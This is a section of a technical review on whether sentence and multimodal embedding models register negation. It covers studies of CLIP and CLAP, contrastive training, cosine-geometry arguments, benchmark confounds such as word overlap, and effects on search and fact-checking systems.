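Two studies from 2026 found that encoders retain some information about negation, so the vectors for texts such as "a cat" and "not a cat" differ by more than noise. However, both studies examined the text encoders of multimodal models, which match captions to images or sounds.

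Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, studied CLIP, a model trained to place images near their captions. For many everyday objects, they subtracted the text vector for the object's name from the vector for the same name with "not". The difference had about 31% of the length of a full embedding. For two vectors of length 1, that corresponds to a cosine of

$$1 - \frac{0.31^2}{2} \approx 0.95$$

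This is about what the baseline gives for adding "not" to a nine-word text, but these phrases had only a few words. For a two-word phrase such as "a cat", the baseline gives 0.82, so "not" moved CLIP's vector much less than it would move an average of word vectors.

The movement was also similar across objects. The difference vectors for different objects had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other, whereas unrelated directions would average about 0. The direction was usually correct as well. When Alshehri and colleagues ranked photographs by the difference vector alone, a photograph without the object ranked above one with it 70% of the time.

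The complete query did far worse. For "no X", a photograph without the object scored higher than one with it only about 11% of the time, because most of the query's vector still represented the object and that part outweighed the negation. A component with 31% of a vector's length makes up only about 10% of its squared length, and the squared length determines how much a component shared by both texts adds to their dot product.

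Alshehri and colleagues then increased the weight of the part of the query vector that the object's vector couldn't account for, and success on negated queries rose from 12% to about 66%. The query vector contained information about the negation, but this information had too little effect on cosine similarity to change the ranking.

This doesn't hold for every kind of negation. The extra component in "not a X" ranked photographs correctly 65% of the time, but the one in "no X" did so only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The component in "neither A nor B" succeeded only 17% of the time because it favoured photographs containing both objects, so amplifying it couldn't help.

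In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) did a similar analysis of CLAP, which matches text to audio. They built 1,000 test items from recordings of everyday sounds and averaged the results over five versions of the model. Each query named some sounds that were present and one that was absent, as in "rain and a dog barking, with no thunder". They compared each query with a version that asked for the absent sound to be present, and with a version that replaced one of the sounds mentioned with a different one.

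Changing "with no thunder" to "with thunder" moved the text vector only 30% as far as replacing a sound did. Reversing the request even changed the vector slightly less than rewording it did. The reversed query scored 1.07 on a scale where an unrelated query scores 0 and a paraphrase scores 1. The vector also only weakly reflected which sound the "no" applied to. Queries that named the same sounds but negated a different one had an average similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.58 when a sound was replaced. A bare list of the sounds, without "no" or any other function word, had a similarity of 0.82 to the full query.

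The negation still had a substantial effect on the search. Kuan and Lee made pairs of recordings that differed only in whether the unwanted sound was present. When queries asked for the sound, the recording containing it scored higher by an average of 0.072. When queries excluded the sound, that recording still scored higher on average, but the margin fell by three-quarters, to 0.018.

These results may overstate the weakness in text retrievers. Captions mostly describe what is present, so CLIP and CLAP are trained on few examples of absence, whereas text retrievers are trained on passages with many denials and exceptions. Some evidence suggests that text-only embeddings contain usable information about negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) proposes reweighting the dimensions of an existing embedding to make it more sensitive to negation. On average, this lowered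 the correlation with human similarity ratings by only about 1%. Reweighting can't add information to a vector, so any improvement must come from information it already contained.

### Training data and the contrastive loss

Petcu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak signal. Popular training datasets contain too little negation, as Hossain and colleagues argued in 2020. Contrastive training is also poorly suited to negation, because a statement and its negation have nearly the same content.

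A shortage of the word "not" in the training data can't be the full explanation. Petcu and colleagues themselves point out that large language models have similar trouble after training on vast amounts of web text, where negation is common. But cross-encoders trained on natural language inference score better on NevIR, which suggests that the kind of data matters.

The number of negations in a retriever's training data matters less than how often a negation distinguishes the right passage from a wrong one. Negations rarely do this when the other passages in a batch are about different subjects. Training on more data like FEVER, which counts passages that contradict a claim as correct results, would even teach a retriever to ignore disagreement.

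The loss function itself has no preference for subject over polarity. With InfoNCE, the push on each negative is proportional to its share of the total in the denominator:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(q,p_i^-)} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s(q,p_i^-)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{j} e^{s(q,p_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the temperature is 0.1, the relevant passage scores 0.80, and the only negative is the same passage with a "not" added, which scores 0.78. The negated passage gets 45% of the softmax probability, so the loss pushes it away about 500 times as hard as it would push an unrelated passage that scored 0.10 in its place. The loss provides no such push when the negatives don't include a negated passage.

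This makes the two explanations hard to separate. Contrastive training can penalise a missed negation heavily, but only if the training data includes the right examples. The similarity between a claim and its denial is therefore partly a result of how the data was chosen, and different data could change it.

### Does contrastive training remove what the language model had?

Many current retrievers start as language models, and contrastive training may remove sensitivity to detail that those models had. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared nine retrievers and three rerankers with the language models they were built from. The comparison used FACTOR, a set of multiple-choice questions that each give an opening text and four possible next sentences. One sentence is correct, and each of the other three contains a small factual error, such as a wrong entity or predicate. For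 example, after an opening about the Telegraph Act, the correct sentence says that such a bill may have been known as a "Telegraph Bill", and a wrong one says "Wireless Bill".

The language models typically chose the correct sentence 60% to 70% of the time, and the retrievers only 25% to 35%. Guessing would give 25%. Across all 12 pairs, the retriever scored 12 to 43 percentage points lower than the language model, with a median difference of 28. Wu and colleagues conclude that contrastive training improves semantic search but reduces factual knowledge.

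The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two kinds of model did different tasks. The language model processed the opening and each candidate together, and its answer was the most predictable candidate. The retriever embedded the opening and each candidate separately, and its answer was the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the opening. A sentence can be true without being especially similar to the one before it, so even a retriever that encoded every relevant fact might do badly. The correct sentences may also have been in the language models' training data, which would make those sentences more predictable for reasons other than truth. A fairer comparison would pool the original language model's vectors and score those by cosine too.

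The rerankers also scored well below the models they came from, even though they read both texts together, as the language models did. This suggests that separate embeddings are not the whole reason for the drop. But a reranker's score is supposed to measure relevance, and all four sentences are relevant.

Wu and colleagues also tested the best retriever, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, with 1,000 candidates per question by adding 996 sentences from other questions. Its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they present as sensitivity to the number of distractors. The result also shows how good the model is at matching subjects, since in four-fifths of the cases it had got right, none of the 996 added sentences outscored the correct one. The model easily distinguished the Telegraph Act from other topics but had trouble distinguishing "Telegraph Bill" from "Wireless Bill".

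In another test, GPT-4.1 reworded the correct sentences to make them as dissimilar to the opening as possible. A retriever and a reranker then chose the correct sentence in only about 30% of the cases they had previously got right. Some drop is expected, because rewording only the correct sentence puts it at a disadvantage. The retriever's result is also close to its ordinary accuracy of 33.3%. If many of its original correct answers were lucky, it would be right about that often after any change in wording.

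*Fact or Facsimile?* gives good evidence that the underlying language models can detect small factual changes that the retrievers' scores don't reflect. It can't show whether contrastive training erased this information or the information remains but doesn't affect the cosine.

### Can one cosine serve every purpose?

A doctor may want trials of a drug whatever their results, while an editor may want one exact statement. Both search the same document vectors, so some compromise between these needs is necessary.

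This alone doesn't require the vectors of opposite claims to be as close together as they often are. If two documents each have a cosine of at least $c$ with the doctor's query, for some positive $c$, their cosine with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$. For $c = 0.8$, this minimum is only 0.28. Even for $c = 0.95$, it is about 0.81, so a paraphrase could still score well above a denial.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that, in models that match images to text, no arrangement of vectors scored by cosine can represent basic content and also handle attributes, spatial relations or negation correctly. If so, training could not fix the problem, however good the data.

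The argument concerns a simplified world. Each object has one representative image and one text, no object is a kind of another, and there are at most as many objects as the vectors have dimensions. All vectors have length 1. Kang and colleagues also suppose that the encoder can put every image and text wherever it ought to go, so that any remaining contradiction must come from the geometry. They set four conditions:

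| Condition | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Content | An image is closer to the names of the objects it shows than to other names. |
| Attributes | A red car with a black ball has a different vector from a black car with a red ball. |
| Spatial relations | Different arrangements have different vectors, and scenes that share an arrangement are closer than scenes that don't. |
| Negation | "Not a chair" is further from "chair" than from any other text. An image of a chair is further from "not a chair" than from any other text. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are. |

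The first step is to find the best vector $v$ for an image that contains objects 1 and 2. It should be close to both and far from the other objects, so Kang and colleagues choose the unit vector that maximises

$$v \cdot x_1 + v \cdot x_2 - \sum_{j=3}^{M} v \cdot x_j \;=\; v \cdot \Big(2x_1 + 2x_2 - \sum_{j=1}^{M} x_j\Big)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector for object $j$ and $M$ is the number of objects. If the vectors of all the objects add up to about zero, the last sum disappears, and the best choice is

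$$v = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\|x_1 + x_2\|}$$

This is superposition, in which the vector for a scene is the sum of the vectors for its parts, scaled to length 1. The same averaging made the Norway sentence hard to tell from its reversal.

Attributes come next. An image of a red car should stay close to the image of a car and move towards the word "red", so its vector is mostly the car's vector plus a little of the one for "red". The vector for a red car with a black ball is then proportional to

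$$(1-\delta)(\text{car} + \text{ball}) + p\,\text{red} + q\,\text{black}$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are small numbers. A black car with a red ball gives exactly the same sum, so the vector has lost track of which object is red. Kang and colleagues make a related argument about spatial relations.

For negation, they space the objects' vectors evenly, so every pair has a cosine of $-1/(M-1)$ and the vectors sum to zero. "Not a chair" should be far from the chair and close to everything else, and the vector that best achieves this is $-x_{\text{chair}}$, directly opposite the chair. But reversing both vectors in a pair doesn't change the angle between them, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are as far apart as "chair" and "penguin". This breaks the last requirement, because the two negations should be closer together than the two objects, given that thousands of things are neither chairs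 nor penguins and nothing in this world is both.

Some evidence suggests that real CLIP vectors behave like sums. If a scene's vector were the sum of $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, one for each object, its cosine with each object's vector would be $1/\sqrt{k}$, which falls from 0.71 for two objects to 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity between a photograph and the name of each object in it also falls as the number of objects rises. Beyond about six to eight objects, the names were no closer to the photograph than to images of random noise.

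### Gaps in the impossibility argument

Kang and colleagues use a stricter requirement in their proof than the conditions they state. The content condition only requires an image to be closer to the right names than to the wrong ones, and many vectors satisfy that. They consider only the vector that maximises a particular total, then show that this choice causes problems for the other conditions. A vector with a lower total might meet all the conditions.

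Kang and colleagues also assume that the object vectors add up to about zero, because random vectors in many dimensions are roughly symmetrical. That symmetry makes their average close to zero, but not their sum. For example, a hundred perpendicular unit vectors add up to a vector of length 10, which is longer than the $2x_1 + 2x_2$ supposed to determine the answer. The assumption holds for the evenly spaced vectors in the negation proof.

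The attribute result depends on "red" adding the same vector to every object. If it added even a slightly different vector to a car than to a ball, the two scenes would have different vectors, which is all the condition requires. Kang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors and found that the cosine between the two scenes stayed at about 1. This suggests that the difference would be too small to be useful, but it does not prove that distinguishing the scenes is impossible.

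For negation, we can avoid the contradiction by giving "not" a direction of its own. Let $n$ be a unit vector perpendicular to all the object vectors, and set

$$\text{not } x = -0.6\,x + 0.8\,n$$

With 101 evenly spaced objects, "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of −0.01. The cosine is −0.6 between "chair" and "not a chair", about 0.01 between "penguin" and "not a chair", and about 0.64 between "not a chair" and "not a penguin". These values meet all the negation requirements, and the content condition still holds because the object vectors haven't moved. The extra direction fits in the space that the proof allows, because 101 evenly spaced vectors occupy only 100 dimensions. The consistent "not" direction that Alshehri and colleagues found in CLIP is a weak version of this arrangement.

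### Does the argument carry over to text retrieval?

Ralev and colleagues apply the argument to text. They assume that each sentence has a single unit vector, that cosine is the only score, and that scoring doesn't compare individual tokens. Their informal theorem states that if an encoder keeps texts close to their main content words, some pairs that differ only in negation, roles or which word an adjective modifies cannot be separated from paraphrases by any fixed margin. They refer to Kang and colleagues for the proof and don't give a full version for text.

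Part of the argument fits text well. Superposition ignores order, so an encoder that only summed word vectors would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector. But the three assumptions describe only how the system compares vectors, so they don't require the encoder to sum word vectors.

The negation condition fits text retrieval poorly. Kang and colleagues require "not a chair" to be further from "chair" than any other text is, which makes sense for finding photographs without chairs. In text search, however, a document saying that Norway will not accept the offer should be much closer to "Norway will accept the offer" than a soup recipe is. Because their proof starts from the opposite requirement, it has little relevance to text retrieval.

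It is also possible to describe an encoder that satisfies all three assumptions and still separates the difficult pairs. Suppose that 70% of a sentence's squared length represents its words, as in the averaging baseline, and 30% represents its exact claim. Paraphrases share the claim part, and different claims have perpendicular ones. For the Norway sentence, the cosines become:

| Text compared with the original | Words only | Words and claim |
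|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with three words replaced | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Role swap | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| One "not" added | 0.949 | 0.664 |

The paraphrase now ranks first. The similarity score between any two different claims shrinks by the same 30%, so documents that don't restate the query keep their order. There are far more possible claims than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, but the angles don't have to be exact. In a space of about 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

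Nobody has built this encoder, and it would have to recognise every paraphrase of every claim. It would also work much better for sentences than for long passages. If a passage makes 20 different claims, and its claim part is the scaled sum of their directions, then each direction has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, with that part. Containing the right claim would add 0.07 to the passage's score, and a difference in ordinary wording could easily outweigh that. The same dilution affects CLIP's embeddings of photographs with many objects, and it may be one reason embedding models have more trouble with an altered sentence in a paragraph than with the sentence alone.

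Scoring texts with a single cosine therefore imposes a trade-off that gets harder as texts get longer, but the geometry still allows opposite claims to be separated. Ralev and colleagues found that training encoders to reject negations and entity replacements made them worse at ordinary search. This experiment is better evidence than their theorem that the trade-off matters in practice.

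## Do the tests exaggerate the failure?

If shared words account for so much of a cosine, a test that compares a negated sentence with a paraphrase gives the negated sentence a large advantage in similarity, regardless of how the model handles "not". People usually reverse a statement by adding or changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. Scott Frias makes this objection in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* and suggests that such tests gave rise to the belief that embeddings can't represent negation.

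### Crossing meaning with word overlap

Frias's balanced design removes this advantage. For the anchor "Norway will accept an offer from Denmark on fishing", its four variants could be:

| Words shared with the anchor | Same claim | Opposite claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Norway will accept an offer from Denmark about fishing. | Norway will reject an offer from Denmark on fishing. |
| None | Oslo is going to say yes to the Danish fisheries proposal. | Oslo is going to say no to the Danish fisheries proposal. |

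A naive test compares "Norway will reject an offer" with "Oslo is going to say yes", which differ in word overlap as well as meaning. The balanced test compares sentences within a row, where the overlap is equal.

Suppose a model gives every variant a cosine of 0.70 with the anchor, then adds 0.20 if the variant shares most of the anchor's words and 0.05 if it makes the same claim. The top row then scores 0.95 and 0.90, and the bottom row 0.75 and 0.70, so the model correctly ranks the variant with the same claim higher in both rows. But in the naive comparison, the rejection scores 0.90 and the faithful rewrite only 0.75. The model fails this comparison every time because sharing words adds four times as much to the score as making the same claim.

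Real encoders behaved much like this. Frias tested them on two tasks, judging whether two hypotheses are the same and judging whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. With the naive comparison, the AUROC for telling same from opposite was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of model configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the other five. With the balanced comparison, it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. An AUROC of zero means that every reversal was more similar to its anchor than any faithful rewrite was to its own.

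The best encoders did even better when the comparison included only complete reversals and paraphrases that both shared about 72% of their words with the anchor. BGE scored 0.90 on the first task and 0.79 on the second, and mxbai, another embedding model, scored 0.895 and 0.82.

How far an edit moves the vector also depends on how much the edited text overlaps with the original. A one-word reversal moved the vector less than a full rewrite did in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When the overlap was equal, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias briefly treated the first result as a main finding about embeddings, but dropped it after a review showed that overlap could explain it.

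These figures come from very little data. Each cell of the design has ten pairs per task, all labelled by one annotator. One author generated all the texts with one language model, mostly as short software and clinical instructions. BGE's score of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00. BGE and mxbai are also the best two of nine configurations, chosen after the results were in, so their scores are probably slightly inflated. Only 8 of the 18 matched comparisons were clearly better than guessing. The contrast between the two designs is much better supported than any individual score, because it appeared in every configuration.

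### Which results does the objection affect?

*Sentence Smith* has the naive shape, so its 29% failure rate on negation partly measures how far models push paraphrases away.

Michail and colleagues largely avoid the problem in ALEE by putting the anchor in another language, and there negation was the easiest of the four edits. But ALEE may understate the failure. Its correct English sentence is the original, while the wrong one is generated from the edited graph, a process that can lose or garble other details. In the 200-language data, the median original has 24 tokens and the median edited version has 20. A model could score the original higher because it is the fuller translation, without detecting the negation. Generating a second English sentence from the unedited graph would be a fair control.

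The objection hardly applies to NevIR, which bans distinguishing words from its queries so that each query overlaps nearly equally with both paragraphs. The dense retrievers that did so badly on it were not ranking familiar wording above unfamiliar wording.

### Real inputs can have the confounded shape

A confounded test can still be realistic. Frias reports the unmatched comparison alongside the balanced one because working systems tend to compare texts like those in the unmatched one. Someone who reverses an instruction usually leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and a system that compares the two versions does not benefit from its encoder's better performance at equal overlap. One deployed check that Frias audited missed all 56 changes in meaning.

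Even the best encoders have this problem, despite scoring well at matched overlap. The cosine cutoff that best separated same from opposite meanings differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the configuration and task. A cutoff that correctly rejects a near-verbatim reversal will therefore tend to reject a loosely worded paraphrase too.

Search sometimes has the same difficulty. If an editor looks up "Norway will accept Denmark's offer" and the database contains a near-verbatim denial and a loosely worded confirmation, word overlap favours the denial. If it contains two versions of the same report, one with a "not", overlap favours neither, and the order depends on how well the encoder registers negation. The naive test therefore understates how much information about negation an embedding contains, but it can be a fair guide to search results when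 a reversal copies the original's wording and the right answer doesn't.

### One "not" against one "the"

Another way to control for overlap is to compare two one-word insertions. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted "not" or an article ("a" or "the") at a random place in Dutch and English sentences. An article should barely change the meaning, so in a good model "not" should move the vector further.

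For each model, one Concept Separation Curve shows the cosines between the originals and the versions with an article, and another shows the cosines between the originals and the versions with "not". The area the two curves share ranges from 0, when they are completely separate, to 1, when they coincide. The table compares short sentences from web pages, mostly under ten tokens, with web sentences of all lengths.

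| Method | Dutch, short | Dutch, all lengths | English, short | English, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (a Dutch BERT model) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF (word counts) | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GroNLP separated the two insertions well in short Dutch sentences, which supports Frias's finding that some encoders register negation when overlap is equal. The curves shared more area for the longer texts in 12 of 14 comparisons across seven methods. Keuren and colleagues conclude that sentence length is the strongest limit on what their method can detect.

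Part of this effect may come from pooling sentences of different lengths into one curve. In the word-averaging baseline, if the vector for "the" has half the squared length of any other word's vector, adding "not" to a 5-word sentence gives a cosine of 0.913 and adding "the" gives 0.953. For a 40-word sentence, the cosines are 0.988 and 0.994. Adding "not" lowers the cosine more than adding "the" at both lengths, but the long sentence with "not" still scores higher than the short one with "the", so the curves overlap. ALEE is better evidence that length matters, because it compares each text only with its own edited version, and accuracy still fell as texts got longer.

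The measure also ignores direction, so a model that moved further for "the" than for "not" could still get a low score. FastText, an older word-vector method, did move further for "the" on short Dutch descriptions of job skills. TF-IDF, which only counts words and gives rarer ones more weight, scored 0.30 on those descriptions, better than four of the neural models. "Not" is rarer than "the", which is probably enough to separate the curves.

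Random placement also produces many ungrammatical sentences, such as "giving not orders", where it is unclear what "not" negates. For MPNet, some cosines were near −1, so adding one word had nearly reversed the vector. Keuren and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reacts to word position. A fault in the set-up seems more likely, because a model that did this would be useless for ordinary search, and retrievers built on MPNet are widely used for that. All the encoders in the study are older, so the scores are a poor guide to current retrievers.

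### What NevIR leaves out

The rule that protects NevIR from the overlap problem also makes it less like ordinary search. Weller and colleagues added it because the query writers in their trials typically quoted the paragraph, including words found in only one of the two paragraphs. Real searchers haven't seen the documents, so they wouldn't copy from them so closely, but their queries will sometimes contain a distinguishing word by chance. NevIR excludes such words, so its scores describe the hard case and can't show whether word matching or dense retrieval handles negation better in practice.

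Workers could also try their queries on all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the dense retrievers in the later test. If they had kept only the queries that fooled it, its score would be unfairly low. It scored 8.1%, in the middle of the range for dense retrievers, so there is no obvious sign of this bias.

Van den Elsen and colleagues criticise pairwise accuracy, which doesn't track the scores search engineers normally use, such as nDCG. Their experiments illustrate the gap. They trained models on NevIR and compared two versions of each, one chosen for its NevIR score alone and one for a balance between NevIR and ordinary search on MS MARCO. They measured ordinary search by mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10), which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, counting zero if that result isn't in the top ten.

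| Model and version | NevIR | MS MARCO MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-mpnet (dense), chosen for NevIR | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| multi-qa-mpnet (dense), balanced | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| MonoT5-base (cross-encoder), chosen for NevIR | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| MonoT5-base (cross-encoder), balanced | 71.6% | 0.30 |

The two versions of the dense retriever score almost the same on NevIR, but one is more than three times as good at ordinary search. A NevIR score is therefore a poor guide to whether a retriever is usable. This doesn't make the test invalid, since a negation test that reproduced the usual rankings would be redundant, but a study should report ordinary search results as well as NevIR scores.

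Their second, more serious criticism is that NevIR has no control showing how well the same models handle similar texts without negation. A low score could mean that a model ignores negation, that it handles this type of text badly in general, or that it misses any difference of five to ten words in a paragraph of 115. General trouble with this type of text is unlikely, because when Bian and colleagues searched the whole NevIR collection, both paragraphs were in the top ten for 93% of queries. But nothing rules out a general insensitivity to small differences, in which case the failure would be as large as NevIR reports but not specific to negation.

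A proper control would pair paragraphs that differ in a date or a cause, for example, under the same ban on distinguishing words. It would be hard to write because if the paragraphs differ only in whether something happened in 1859 or 1895, the query can't mention either year.

NevIR also gives the model only two documents to rank. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. A forced choice between near-identical texts makes the failure as visible as possible, but many collections will rarely contain both a paragraph and an edited copy of it. The small collection doesn't explain the low scores, though, since Bian and colleagues' hybrid also scored well below chance when it searched all the passages.

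### Edits written and judged by language models

Large test sets increasingly use a language model to write the edits, and often use the same model or a second one to check them. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o for both in testing whether retrievers can match an edited claim from social media to the right fact-check in collections of 14,231 and 59,951 fact-checks. In a sample reviewed by people, GPT-4o had applied 96.7% of the edits correctly. As a checker, it approved no invalid edits but rejected about 44% of the valid ones. If it tends to reject the subtler edits, the results will mainly reflect how retrievers handle the plainer ones.

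ALEE has a similar problem with its filter, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The filter discards an edit if either sentence very probably follows from the other. This makes sense for negations, but when the edit replaces "penguin" with "bird", the new sentence should follow from the original, so the filter tends to discard good examples. From 1,012 English sentences, the filter kept 558 negations and only 216 of these replacements. Michail and colleagues checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand and judged at least 99% valid, but such a check can't show what the filter removed.

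Automatic checking also can't determine what the right answer should be. In *When Claims Evolve*, a post saying "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" and a post saying the opposite need the same fact-check, so the ideal retriever returns the same result for both. On the smaller collection, plain negation cut the score of Sentence-T5-large by 27.2 points, and double negation cut it by 14.7. The smaller loss suggests that the second negation partly cancelled the first. That would count as a success in a composition test, but here both losses count as errors. Either edit slightly improved the score of all-MiniLM-L12-v2.

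Entity replacement is ambiguous in the same data. Magomere and colleagues include nicknames for the same person as well as changes such as "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", which they describe as keeping the original meaning. For their purpose, a fact-check of the first claim may well apply to the second, but the change matters to someone looking up which university did the study.

### Broader tests of robustness

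Two benchmarks test these edits along with other changes to a text. One of them, *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025), compares five commercial embedding models with simple measures such as the Jaccard index. One of its tests compares long documents with their summaries, noisy copies (with random capitals, deleted characters or digits for letters) and altered copies (with changes such as negation or shuffled words). Every noisy copy must be closer to the original than the summary is, and the summary must be closer than any altered copy. The best embedding model scored 0.319 out of 1, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011.

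The overlap problem recurs here in an extreme form. An article with its words shuffled keeps all of them, while news summaries average 56 tokens and the articles 781. A test that requires the summary to be closer to the original than the shuffled article repeats the naive comparison, and it isn't clear that a summary should be closer than a complete article with only its sentences out of order.

The score is hard to interpret because *SAGE* defines it in two ways. The main text defines it as the share of documents that meet all the conditions at once, and the appendix as the average share that meet each of three conditions. The results fit the appendix's definition. The Levenshtein ratio, which compares texts character by character, scored between 0.331 and 0.335 on all three datasets, about what a method would get if it always met one condition and never met the other two. The condition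 it met is presumably that noisy copies score higher than the summary. If so, text-embedding-3-small failed even that condition almost every time, and its very low score partly reflects its sensitivity to garbled spelling.

*SAGE* also reports that the Jaccard index detects added or removed text better than any embedding model, by 0.905 to 0.794. The scoring formula largely explains this. When filler text amounting to a proportion $p$ of the document goes in, Goel and colleagues set the correct similarity at

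$$1 - \frac{p}{1+p} = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

If the filler shares no words with the document and repeats its own words about as often as the document does, the Jaccard index is also $1/(1+p)$, because the shared words make up that fraction of all the distinct words. When the filler is as long as the document, the Jaccard index and the target score are both 0.50. The word-averaging baseline gives a cosine of about 0.71 and is penalized, although 0.50 is not a more correct measure of similarity in meaning. When the test removed text instead of adding it, Jaccard no longer led, averaging 0.85 against 0.87 for Cohere's embed-v4.0.

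*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) examines the other half of the triplet problem, texts that keep their meaning but change their wording. It uses a language model, Gemma 3, to paraphrase, summarise, expand or translate the inputs of existing benchmarks. The 16 embedding models lost an average of 8.4 points on English datasets and about 2 on multilingual ones. Translation caused much of the English loss, partly because some of the models handle only English. Without translation, the average English loss was 4.6 points.

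People gave a sample of the rewrites 4,800 ratings, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for quality. For most types of rewrite, the ratings had little relation to how far the vector moved, so bad rewriting is unlikely to explain most of the loss. Some of the loss may still be legitimate, since people's similarity ratings for sentence pairs differed by an average of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 5 before and after paraphrasing. Frank and Afli also saw signs that some paid raters had used a language model, even though the raters had confirmed that they hadn't.

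HTEB supports Frias's point that a model can fail a triplet because of the paraphrase as much as the negation, since ordinary rewording alone lowers the scores of strong models. In three model families, larger versions scored higher overall, but the gap between original and rewritten English texts stayed at around five points. HTEB includes no negations or replaced entities, so it can't show how often a model scores a paraphrase below a reversal.

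## When does the failure matter in a working system?

A denial that scores as high as a paraphrase does harm only if a system acts on the score. A search engine uses similarity to choose which results to show, and a person or a language model then reads them. Other programs compare similarity with a fixed cutoff and act on the outcome without anyone reading the two texts, so an embedding that is good enough for search can still be unsafe for them.

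### When someone reads the results

A doctor searching for trials of a stroke drug is little affected if a retriever scores positive and negative findings similarly, because both appear on the first page of results and the doctor can read which is which. Ignoring negation causes problems when the system can return only one of the two, or when the reader never sees the words that distinguish them.

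In an example from Weller and colleagues, Google Search answered a query about what to do after a seizure with a list that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The list came from a University of Utah Health page, which gave it as things *not* to do. The search had found a suitable page, but the step that extracted the list left out the "do not". A better embedding of the page wouldn't have helped, although Weller and colleagues present the example as a failure to catch a negation. Systems that split documents into passages before embedding them can make the same mistake if the warning and the list end up in different passages.

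### Finding evidence against a claim

Sometimes the user is looking for text that denies a claim. In a 2025 biomedical track of TREC, a long-running series of search competitions, each system received a sentence from a medical answer. It had to find up to three PubMed articles that supported the sentence and up to three that contradicted it.

*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used BM25 to fetch 1,000 abstracts and kept only sentences matching one of 23 clinical negation patterns. A language model trained on medical inference then picked out the contradictions. The team developed the entry on SciFact, a set of 5,183 abstracts, using 124 claims with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for each kind of evidence, where 1 means the first result was always right.

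| Method | Contradicting | Supporting |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, no negation filter | 0.109 | 0.927 |
| BM25 and dense retrieval, no filter | 0.385 | 0.859 |
| BM25 with filter | 0.750 | 0.810 |
| Dense retrieval with filter | 0.766 | 0.786 |
| Dense retrieval with 25 negative queries and a special score | 0.023 | 0.988 |

In the table, dense retrieval with the filter found contradictions slightly better than BM25 did, and without the filter, adding dense retrieval to BM25 helped a great deal. These results don't support Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that word matching suits this task better, or their attribution of the 0.023 to vectors that don't distinguish negation. The filter probably explains most of the improvement in the filtered systems, although they also searched twice as deep. BM25's clearer advantage is that it doesn't require embedding PubMed's roughly 30 million documents.

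The paper's worked example suggests that the scoring formula contributed to the 0.023, because the search found a contradiction and the formula then cancelled most of the evidence for it. The claim is that the protein ALDH1 is associated with better breast cancer outcomes, but the abstract reports that it is associated with a poor prognosis. The inference model compared the two texts in both directions. It gave contradiction a probability of 0.99 in one direction and agreement a probability of 1.00 in the other, so each averaged about 0.50. The formula then subtracted half of the agreement and added a small bonus for negative words, giving a final score of 0.267. The example also shows a risk of filtering by negation patterns, since the abstract contradicts the claim with the word "poor" and doesn't use "not".

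Results on the full PubMed collection were much worse. The entry's F1 score for contradictions was 8.57 out of 100, still second among the teams, and the best run scored 15.67. Human assessors checked eight runs and found that three had no valid contradictions and the best had a precision of 8.3%. Contradicting articles are rare, and a method that works on 5,000 abstracts can make far more errors when it searches 30 million.

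### Effects on generated answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads the retrieved documents and writes an answer. No study appears to have measured how often a retriever's failure on a negation or an entity makes that answer wrong. Abrishamchian and colleagues cite evidence that when the retrieved documents cover more of the needed information, the answers do too, but their benchmark tests only retrieval.

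The TREC track partly measures this. In a separate task, systems wrote answers with citations, and an automatic evaluation found that, on average, 1.62% of citations contradicted the sentence they were attached to. This rate doesn't separate retrieval errors from writing errors, and it misses answers that faithfully repeat a wrong source. A system can also get a perfect score by never retrieving opposing evidence. Sahoo and colleagues' answers had no contradicting citations, but the team had left its contradiction search out of that task.

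*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tests what happens when a model receives conflicting documents. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. For a question about vaping, one page warns of "popcorn lung" and the other denies any harm.

| Pages in the prompt | Mean accuracy |
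|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
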